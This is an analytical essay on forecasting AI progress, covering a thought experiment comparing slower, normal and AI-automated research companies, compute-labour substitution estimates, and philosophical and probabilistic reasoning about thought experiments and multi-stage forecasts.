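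A lack of data wouldn't stop all five projects. OmegaStar gets most of its experience from playing games, and the creatures of Crystal Nights get theirs from a simulated world, so both can turn computation into training data. But a commenter with experience in aerospace pointed out that engineering simulations like those in Skunkworks are often limited by a lack of good measurements, for instance of how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, and that collecting them takes time in the physical world. Kokotajlo agreed that this could undermine Skunkworks, but not Crystal Nights, where the physics has to be rich enough for intelligence to evolve but needn't be accurate. His 5 per cent for unknown difficulties may be a reasonable allowance for a data shortage that defeats every project at once. Amp(GPT-7), as he described it, would almost certainly have run short of data, and its builders would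 have had to redesign it.

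## A thought experiment about slower and faster AI companies

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the same researchers get vastly more computing power. A thought experiment from May 2025 instead keeps computing power fixed and replaces an AI company's entire research staff with AI systems. The question is how much faster the company's algorithms would improve.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach this question from the opposite direction, by imagining a company with too few people and too little time. Nobody has experience of a company with 200,000 brilliant researchers who think fifty times faster than people do. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who wrote most of the post, hoped readers would find it easier to judge how badly the slower company would do, and could then use that judgment to estimate the gain from automating research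 and development.

### Three companies with equal compute

NormalCorp is a frontier AI company of the near future, SlowCorp is a hobbled version of it, and AutomatedCorp has replaced its staff with AI. The comparison in *Slow corporations* gives them these resources:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
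| Staff quality | Median of a frontier AI company | Like today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and an H100-year is the work one H100 does in a year. The companies have different numbers of chips because their researchers have different amounts of time to work. AutomatedCorp's researchers do fifty years of work in one calendar year, so computers seem fifty times slower to them. Greenblatt therefore describes their hardware as 200,000 chips running for fifty years, instead of 10 million running for one. He asks readers to ignore that a company that really had fifty years could also run very long experiments.

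Greenblatt took the staffing figures from the scenario *AI 2027*, and his own estimates were similar. The fiftyfold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock. He assumes that each AI researcher running at this speed uses about ten H100s, so 200,000 AI researchers would use 2 million chips, a fifth of the company's hardware.

The mix of people and machines differs enormously between the companies. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee, NormalCorp has 2,500 and AutomatedCorp has one.

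### The argument from symmetry

The first step is to guess how long NormalCorp would take to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time and a fifth as many employees, none of them better than the median. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, which would make SlowCorp about ten times less productive.

The second step compares this with the jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Working time again grows fiftyfold, but the staff also grows fiftyfold instead of fivefold, and everyone is now world-class. AutomatedCorp should therefore be at least about ten times more productive than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster has to explain the difference. Conversely, a reader who thinks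 SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation.

He made the change in staff numbers unequal on purpose. Doubling a research team rarely doubles its output, because people duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, and the loss grows with the size of the team. Economists often represent this with an exponent below 1, so that multiplying the staff by $n$ is worth as much as multiplying everyone's speed by $n^e$. Greenblatt in effect uses an exponent of 0.7 for the small companies and 0.3 for the large ones:

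$$5^{0.7} \approx 3.1 \qquad 50^{0.3} \approx 3.2$$

The two changes in staff then have about the same effect. An exponent of 0.3 is a severe penalty. When a commenter argued that a thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over, Greenblatt replied that the harshest exponent he had heard of was about 0.4, and that even then, fifty times more workers would give a fivefold gain in speed.

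He considered two other differences between the jumps. A week may be too short for people to get anything started. If so, the reader can give SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. A few outstanding researchers may also matter more than a good average, so losing them could hurt SlowCorp more than having 200,000 of them helps AutomatedCorp. He could have corrected for this by making AutomatedCorp's best researchers superhuman, but thought readers would find this change harder to imagine.

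Making algorithmic progress twenty times faster would speed up overall AI progress by less than that, because some of it comes from adding more chips. Greenblatt still thought a speed-up of more than twentyfold would probably bring at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in one year. He considered the size of AutomatedCorp's speed-up the biggest crux in disputes about whether automated research would make AI improve very rapidly.

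The same reasoning has since appeared more prominently in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were "ten times fewer or slower", and offer this as a reason to expect large gains from a bigger and faster workforce.

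### One slowdown, several speed-ups

Whether the inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp works depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one, with equal weights on compute $K$ and research labour $L$, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

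Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back output. At exactly 1 the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{KL}$. Let NormalCorp have one unit of each input, and change only its labour by a factor of fifty:

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Output with a fiftieth of the labour | Output with fifty times the labour |
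|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falls about 3-fold | Rises about 16-fold |
| 1 | Falls about 7-fold | Rises about 7-fold |
| 0.5 | Falls about 25-fold | Rises slightly less than 2-fold |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of any real company. It shows that the slowdown and the speed-up match only when the elasticity is 1. At 0.5, adding labour can never more than double output, because the researchers run out of compute to test their ideas. In this example, even unlimited labour can raise output tenfold only if the elasticity is about 0.77 or more.

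Readers can't tell from their guess about SlowCorp which row of the table applies, so two forecasters who agree about SlowCorp can still disagree widely about AutomatedCorp. Combining the changes in speed and staff, and leaving quality aside, SlowCorp has about 1/154 as much effective labour as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much. Suppose a reader is sure that SlowCorp would be a tenth as productive as NormalCorp, and we choose the weight on labour to fit. With an elasticity of 1, the weight is 0.46, and AutomatedCorp is about ten times as productive as NormalCorp. With an elasticity of 0.5, the weight is only 0.06, and AutomatedCorp is 6 per cent more productive than NormalCorp.

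Spending gives a hint about labour's weight, because in this model an efficient company spends on each input in proportion to its weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, a tenfold slowdown implies an elasticity of about 0.83 and a speed-up of a little over three. That would be a large gain, but far below 20. Salaries may understate labour's importance, however, if companies would gladly pay for faster researchers but can't find any.

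### Seven orders of magnitude and the slow aliens

Greenblatt anticipated this objection and illustrated it with wheat farming. A farmer with a hundred times less water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times more water and the same land would gain little. Perhaps AI companies have likewise balanced their spending on staff and chips, so losing labour would slow them more than adding it would speed them up.

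Greenblatt doubted that this made a big difference. The compute available for AI research had grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, and research had kept advancing. He argued that if labour and compute were useful only in a narrow range of proportions, such a large change should have made that apparent. He also pointed out that companies can't just hire much faster or better researchers, so there is no reason to think human abilities are at exactly the point where more labour stops helping.

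In his other reply, he imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do. Their best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, and they have about as much compute as we do. The jump from their NormalCorp to their AutomatedCorp would resemble our jump from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. If we are right that SlowCorp is much worse than NormalCorp, an alien would be wrong to argue that compute limits everything and so faster researchers would hardly help. Unless we have some reason to think our position differs from theirs, we should expect a similar gain from our own jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

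The argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human researchers happen to work at the best possible speed. But we do know something about our position. The aliens have the same computers as us and far less labour to use them with, and a company free to choose would normally spend less on chips until the two were in better balance. Human companies have made this choice, and the spending shares in the previous example measure it. Greenblatt allowed for this kind of exception, saying that an analysis of how labour and compute work together, or experiments, could override the symmetry. He doubted that anyone could do the analysis reliably without experiments.

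### Near-frontier experiments

A commenter on *Slow corporations* called the reply about seven orders of magnitude a "strawman", arguing that the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Companies have far more compute than in 2012, but their largest models have grown too, so that number may not have risen. If it hasn't, the growth of compute since AlexNet isn't evidence about what happens when labour grows and the number of such experiments doesn't.

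By the post's figures, AutomatedCorp's compute for a year is about $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Greenblatt imagined a frontier model trained with roughly $10^{28}$ FLOP, so the company could run about thirty experiments at full scale. Its 200,000 researchers would have fifty years of thinking time to plan them. If results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute are nearly as informative, the company could run 30,000 experiments instead.

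Greenblatt found it implausible that researchers would learn so little from experiments on smaller but still very large models. The commenter asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Such models may be too weak to learn those skills, in which case researchers would learn no more from a thousand experiments on them than from one. Another reader guessed that developers usually test a new training method within a factor of 100 of the final scale before they trust it, but had no first-hand knowledge.

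Greenblatt then suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. If it optimised for training runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP, it would give up about three orders of magnitude of training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate. At twenty times that rate, it would make up the loss in about ten weeks. The commenter agreed that the strategy was plausible. It works only if researchers can get the abilities they want from a model of that size, and neither Greenblatt nor the commenter could say whether that is possible.

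He also pointed out that a strict version of the objection would imply that nearly all past research is worthless for future systems, because it used much smaller models. Yet developers still use old inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. His opponent replied that old gains do accumulate, but each new one takes more resources. By then, their disagreement had narrowed to how often findings carry over from small models to large ones, which is an empirical question.

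### Which SlowCorp do readers imagine?

Other objections concern the guess about SlowCorp. One commenter couldn't see what a researcher would do with 625,000 chips. SlowCorp couldn't complete an ordinary large training run, because those take longer than a week. The commenter thought the company would "flounder and die immediately", mainly because its methods suit a different mix of labour and compute.

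If AI companies had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints, they would have developed different methods. They would spread large training runs over many more chips to finish in a day, and use automated searches to choose settings that people now choose by hand. This adapted SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than a company suddenly put under the same constraints. It is also the better comparison for AutomatedCorp, whose researchers have fifty years to adapt their methods. Readers who imagine the unadapted company will overestimate the slowdown, and the symmetry argument will then lead them to overestimate the speed-up. The commenter tried to imagine the adapted company but had no intuition about it, because nobody knows what that world would look like.

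Another reader changed SlowCorp's timetable so that 200,000 chips run for fifty years, as at AutomatedCorp, while 800 employees meet for one four-hour session each year. Each employee works about 200 hours in total, slightly more than the 168 hours in a week, and the company's total compute is unchanged. The reader expected this version to achieve much more than the original SlowCorp. A training run usually doesn't go ten times faster on ten times as many chips, because the chips spend too much of their time moving data.

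Greenblatt had told readers to ignore this problem, and suggested imagining that SlowCorp's chips are fifty times faster instead of fifty times more numerous. The reader accepted the point but still had the intuition. Hofstadter and Dennett's advice about knobs applies here, because the step from NormalCorp to SlowCorp changes working time, staff numbers, staff quality and the number of chips at once. A reader who feels that SlowCorp is hopeless may be reacting to the chips.

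Another commenter proposed a simpler version, in which AI researchers are just additional people who can think for longer between experiments. The question is then how much better an experiment gets when its designers spend fifty weeks on it instead of one. The commenter suspected that the returns diminish sharply, because researchers develop good judgment about experiments mostly by running them. This version makes it clearer what faster thinking is supposed to achieve when compute is fixed, and it leaves out the irrelevant hardware problems.

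### Estimates from company data

The elasticity can be measured, at least in principle. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, companies buy more compute per employee, and the size of the response indicates how well one input replaces the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this approach on 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

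Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. When they replaced total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, as the commenter on Greenblatt's post had proposed, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional labour is useless without more experiments. In the equal-weights example, fifty times more labour raises output about nineteenfold with an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all with an elasticity of zero.

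Both estimates are uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, the elasticity in the basic model fell to 0.89. With data from 2020 onwards it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values below 1. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second model is supposed to measure how companies vary it. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second model's estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

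Whitfill and Wu's question also differed slightly from Greenblatt's. They asked whether progress could keep accelerating without limit on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort, and unlimited acceleration would require new ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers alone could bring it about. They considered that implausible. But the cap can be high. At an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights, it is about 270 times NormalCorp's output, and fifty times more labour still multiplies output by nearly six. A forecaster who accepts that compute must eventually limit research could therefore still expect a large speed-up at first.

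Theoretical models have generally assumed an answer to whether compute will be a bottleneck. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes the elasticity between compute and scientists is 1 and tests how much its results depend on that choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks in AI research are complements, so that slow progress on one holds back the rest. Such models are useful for working out the consequences of their assumptions, but citing them as evidence for either answer would be circular.

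The question was still open in September 2026. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think a software-driven explosion is probably impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better research might extend this. Chan and colleagues also note that a large training run can take three months or more, a limit that the equal-compute set-up hides. To a researcher who thinks fifty times faster than a person, three months would feel like more than twelve years.

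### What AI researchers name as limits

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Some participants saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

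Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the relevant work, but they have a financial interest in its success, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The interviews therefore show that many experts are thinking about compute, but not how much limited compute would slow AutomatedCorp down. Field and colleagues mention two earlier interview studies about bottlenecks, which had only eight and five participants.

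### Does the speed-up sustain itself?

Suppose AutomatedCorp is twenty times more productive. Its progress might still slow down again if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than its AI researchers improve. Greenblatt recognised this, but thought returns were unlikely to fall so steeply that the company gained little. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including Whitfill and Wu, tried to work out when acceleration would sustain itself without more chips or people.

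They multiply three quantities. The first is the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They estimate it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second, $\varepsilon$, is the increase in research effort from a more capable model. The third is the improvement in models that comes from better algorithms. To measure it they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points. Acceleration sustains itself if

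$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

so $\varepsilon$ has to exceed about 0.15. Roughly speaking, each additional point on the index must make a company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the earlier model found no clear benefit to engineers, and a trial by the research organisation METR found that AI tools slowed them down. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

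Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect the effect per point to be rising, since the newest models have changed research much more than early ones did, and an average over 16 points would hide this. In a METR (2026) note on an earlier version of the work, two of its authors called the calibration "very loose". They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

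### What the companies report about themselves

Companies that develop AI have the best information on how much it speeds up their research, but their published figures are self-reported, and they have commercial reasons to look advanced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's claims that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and that AI did 26 per cent of its R&D work under only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

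None of these figures measures algorithmic progress. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, especially if AI writes longer programs or if a shortage of chips still delays the important experiments. The figures also come from a period when the companies were adding compute as well as AI labour, so we can't tell from them what more labour does when compute stays the same.

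OpenAI's figures on how it uses its compute may be more informative. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about \$600 in late August. A company that moves chips from experiments to agents presumably thinks the extra labour is worth more than the experiments it gives up. This is weak evidence against the view that labour is useless without more experiments, because the share started very low and OpenAI hasn't said how large it became.

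### Testing the symmetry directly

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing the results. AI labour would make this cheaper, because a company can change the number of agents more easily than the number of employees. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

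The survey would be a small version of Greenblatt's thought experiment, asking people who know the work about changes to only one or two variables at a time. Its weakness is that doubling is too small a change. In the equal-weights example, doubling labour raises output by 46 per cent at an elasticity of 2, by 41 per cent at 1 and by 33 per cent at 0.5. Managers' answers would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points to tell these cases apart, whereas multiplying labour by fifty would raise output sixteenfold, sevenfold and less than twofold respectively. An experiment with agents could go much further than doubling and show whether the gains shrink as each agent's share of the chips gets smaller.

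## What logic and probability allow an imagined scenario to show

Kokotajlo's example of five projects and Greenblatt's example of three companies both use an imagined situation to support a claim about the real world. Nobody has observed either situation, so it isn't obvious how anyone could know the outcome. Philosophers of science have long argued about this problem, mostly with examples from physics. Their two best-known answers have different consequences for claims about technology.

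### Norton and Brown on where the knowledge comes from

Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that thinking can only transform what people already know about the world, not produce new facts about it. He therefore regards thought experiments as disguised arguments whose premises come from experience, though the story may leave some of them unstated. He supports this by rewriting famous cases as numbered premises. Einstein, for example, imagined measuring a spinning disk with rods. Special relativity implies that rods laid along the edge contract, because they move lengthwise, while rods laid along the radius keep their length. More rods then fit around the edge than Euclidean geometry predicts, so the disk's geometry isn't Euclidean. The conclusion follows from special relativity and school geometry, and the picture of the disk only makes the steps easier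 to understand.

Brown argues in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* that a few thought experiments do more than this. His favourite is Galileo's, which tests Aristotle's theory that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If you tie a musket ball to a cannon ball, the pair is heavier than the cannon ball alone, so it should fall faster. But the slower musket ball should also drag on the cannon ball, so the pair should fall more slowly. The theory contradicts itself, and the obvious way to avoid the contradiction is to accept that all bodies fall at the same speed.

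Brown stresses that Galileo reached his conclusion without any new observation. The conclusion is also not a truth of logic. The speed of a falling body could depend on its colour without contradiction, because tying two red balls together doesn't make anything redder. Brown concludes that people can sometimes perceive a law of nature with the mind's eye, much as some mathematicians believe they perceive numbers and sets. He accepts that such perceptions can be mistaken.

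He also objects that rewriting a thought experiment as an argument doesn't prove that it was one. Someone could restate every judgment that one person is bigger than another as a count of molecules, but people judge size by shape. He gives the example of a picture that makes a formula for the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + ... + *n* visible at a glance. On Norton's view, the picture must be a sketch of the usual proof by mathematical induction. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians, about half say they see induction in the picture and half insist they don't.

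Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute, because Brown's kind of insight would hardly help them even if it exists. He claims it for only a few thought experiments, which he says reveal laws of nature. Whether an evolutionary search with $10^{35}$ FLOP would find a useful design depends instead on many particular facts about networks, simulations and data. Even Galileo's thought experiment doesn't predict what happens at a real tower. Brown points out that cannon balls land before musket balls there, because of air resistance, which the thought experiment leaves out. A claim about technology therefore needs premises from experience, and readers can ask what they are and whether they are true.

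One of Norton's own examples concerns a machine. A helicopter rotor that pushes down a mass $m$ of air each second at speed $v$ produces a lift of $mv$. If its radius doubles, it sweeps four times the area. If it also turns at half the speed, the air moves half as fast and the mass moved per second is $2m$, so the lift stays the same:

$$2m \times \frac{v}{2} = mv$$

Repeating this forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that stands still but produces the original lift. Yet a rotor at rest produces no lift at any finite size, so the same kind of reasoning implies that an infinitely large one produces none either. Norton uses such pairs to show that thought experiments can support opposite conclusions, and that at least one of the two arguments must then contain a false premise or a bad step. Here the first argument fails at its last step, because lift that stays the same after any finite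 number of doublings need not stay the same when the speed is exactly zero.

A scenario with twelve more orders of magnitude avoids this mistake because it stops at a finite number. But the rotor story has another flaw, more typical of engineering: it ignores the weight of the blades. If the blades weigh 1 per cent of the lift at first and four times as much after each doubling of the radius, then after four doublings they weigh about two and a half times what the rotor can lift. Each doubling looks just like the one before, but a factor too small to mention at the start ends up deciding the result. The supply of text was such a factor in the plan for GPT-7.

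Writing out the argument exposes such premises but adds no support for them. *The material theory of induction and the epistemology of thought experiments* (Stuart, 2020) discusses another of Norton's views, that an inductive argument is justified by the facts behind it rather than by its form. "Every larger language model so far has been better, so the next one will be" has the same form as "every swan so far has been white, so the next one will be", which worked in Europe and failed in Australia. Whether to trust the argument about models depends on what one knows about why they improve. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) uses this view against Norton, arguing that by his own standards logical form is never what makes a thought experiment good.

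### When a layperson's plan sets a lower bound

Much of the persuasive force of imagined projects comes from a simple inference. A layperson can think of a way to do something, so experts with more knowledge and several years to spend could do at least that. Part of this is sound. Experts can choose among all the plans they know, and the layperson's can be one of them, so their best plan can't be worse than the layperson's. In terms of probability,

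$$P(\text{experts succeed}) \geq P(\text{the plan works and the experts try it})$$

Suppose someone asks whether a construction company could move 10,000 tonnes of earth in a year. A layperson imagines 200 people with wheelbarrows working for 250 days. Each person has to move 200 kilograms a day, which is a few loads, and anyone who has done some gardening knows this is possible. The company could do at least that, and far more with excavators. The inference works because the layperson has good reason to believe every step of the plan.

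The same inference fails for a chain that the sixteenth-century engineer Simon Stevin imagined, looped over a frictionless ridge with a slope on each side. Even if one slope is longer and holds more links, the chain stays still, since otherwise it would be a perpetual motion machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach thought that people get this right because of "instinctive knowledge" from past experience. But a layperson might expect the heavier side to pull the chain round, with new links always replacing those that slide off, and might propose it as an engine. The parts are ordinary and the motion is easy to picture. Experts given this design couldn't do "at least that", and would use their expertise to reject it.

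So the lower bound is only as firm as the layperson's grounds for thinking that the plan would work. People have moved earth and handled chains, but nobody has handled a network with $10^{17}$ parameters, and instinct about one has little experience behind it. The experts' skill doesn't repair a plan that can't work, though it may supply a different one. Suppose that a plan has a 30 per cent chance of working as described, and that if it doesn't work, experts have a 50 per cent chance of finding another way. The total is

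$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.65$$

Only the 30 per cent comes from the plan. The 50 per cent is a judgment about the research field and needs its own evidence, such as how often researchers have rescued similar projects. When a scenario's author tells readers to imagine the best version of each project, readers can easily attribute the whole 65 per cent to the plan.

A lower bound on what experts could do is not a lower bound on what they will have done by a given year, because they may not have tried the plan. For instance, nobody seemed to have spent the three dollars on a simulated worm.

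### What a failure of imagination proves

"I can't see how anyone would do it" and "I can't see how it could fail" both describe an unsuccessful search, the first for a workable method and the second for a fatal flaw. How much the search proves depends on how likely the person was to find the method or flaw if it existed.

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the thing exists, and $d$ the probability that the searcher would find it if it did. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it exists after a search that found nothing:

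$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

With $p$ at 50 per cent, the results are these:

| Chance of finding it if it exists | Chance that it exists after an unsuccessful search |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9 per cent |

A layperson who spends five minutes trying to think of a cure for a disease belongs in the top row and should hardly change their mind if they come up with nothing. The same holds for a layperson who can't find a flaw in a proposed cure. A specialist field that has looked hard for decades may belong in the bottom row, in which case its failure to find a method is real evidence that none exists.

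The chance of noticing a flaw also depends on how much the author has specified. A paragraph about evolving a simulated brain gives a reviewer far less to check than a blueprint does, so even an excellent reviewer may not find the fatal detail, because the author hasn't chosen it yet. Kokotajlo's inability to describe how all his projects might fail was therefore weak support for his inside-view answer of 99 per cent. This also explains how the critic could expect some detail of the brain simulation to be very difficult without being able to say which. But such a critic can't claim much confidence either, since the same complaint would fit every unfinished plan, including those that later worked.

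Some claims of impossibility rest on more than a failed search. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because conservation of energy rules out every design, including those nobody has thought of, so they don't need to examine each one. When a sceptic says that no amount of computation could produce some ability, one can ask whether the claim rests on a law of this kind or only on a list of methods that don't seem promising. Such a list can be incomplete, as the example of Lucretius's spear shows.

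### Ten steps at 90 per cent

A plan usually needs several things to go right. The conjunction rule is that two events together can't be more probable than either of them alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \leq P(A)$$

As before, $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given $A$. If a project has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all ten succeed is

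$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A reader who checks each step and finds it very likely to succeed may conclude that the whole project is too, although it will probably fail. For the project to have a 90 per cent chance of success, each step needs a chance of about 99 per cent.

The conjunction rule is compatible with the usual advice on thought experiments because the two concern different claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thought experiment improves as its author adds relevant detail. Under the rule, each added detail lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged. Detail lets a reader check whether a method could work. If the method passes, the reader can be more confident that some method of this kind would succeed, but less confident that events will follow this exact story. Readers make a mistake when they transfer the added confidence to the exact story,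 as people often do in psychological experiments.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the rule to AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. This standard is demanding, and it differs from the definition of transformative AI, which is based on the AI's consequences. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the arrival of AGI by 2043 into ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

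| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running cost below \$25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Massive growth in production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% |
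| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4 per cent, although only one of them is below 40 per cent and their geometric mean is about 58 per cent. For the product to reach 10 per cent, the geometric mean would have to be 79 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that almost any framework with ten factors will produce a low answer.

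### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the misuse of such products the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example, which the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* retells, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

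Trump's nomination surprised many people, so the article doesn't fault Silver for his low estimate in advance. It suggests that Silver judged the later stages by what he believed in August 2015. If Trump had already made it through four stages, Silver would have been wrong about his appeal, and the later stages would be easier for Trump than Silver had estimated. The article adds that people find it harder to change their minds enough in response to a success they only imagine than to one they have seen.

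A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether a problem is easy or hard and gives each possibility 50 per cent. If it is easy, each step has a 99 per cent chance, and if it is hard, 81 per cent. The chance of the first step is the average, 90 per cent. The chance of all ten steps is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.99^{10} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.81^{10} \approx 0.51$$

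instead of 0.35. After nine successes the problem is probably an easy one, and the forecaster should give the tenth step 96 per cent. Nothing is wrong with multiplication here. The mistake would be to go on using 90 per cent for every step.

A forecaster can also go wrong by treating a stage as necessary when the event can happen without it. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. People also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look improbable. If ten stages each have a true chance of 95 per cent and a cautious forecaster gives each one 90, the small errors compound, and the estimated chance of all ten happening is about 35 per cent instead of 60.

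Yudkowsky recommended giving up the method. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk (2016), defended it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had criticized his estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen at death could one day be revived. Kaufman agreed that all the errors on Yudkowsky's list are real. He had made the last one himself, since his first version had so many "other" categories that the chance of failure for miscellaneous reasons came to 75 per cent. But he had used conditional probabilities throughout, and he saw only one main route to revival. He admitted that it is hard to reason as if one had really seen the earlier steps succeed, and he took this as a reason to trust such forecasts less.

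He also argued that two bad examples can't show that the method usually fails. Businesses often estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares that pass each stage, and in Kaufman's experience this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. This supports multiplying when each stage can be measured, as it can when a business sees thousands of visitors pass or drop out. We can't measure the steps to AGI this way, because we haven't observed many civilisations trying to invent it. Without measured rates, breaking the problem into steps is mainly useful for finding out where people disagree.

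Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both main criticisms. They chose broad steps that don't assume a particular algorithm, and they adjusted their estimates to fit a world close to AGI. They expect much faster construction of chip factories and power plants there, but also more regulation and a greater risk of war, because rival countries might feel threatened. So conditioning on the success of earlier steps doesn't always raise the probabilities of later ones.

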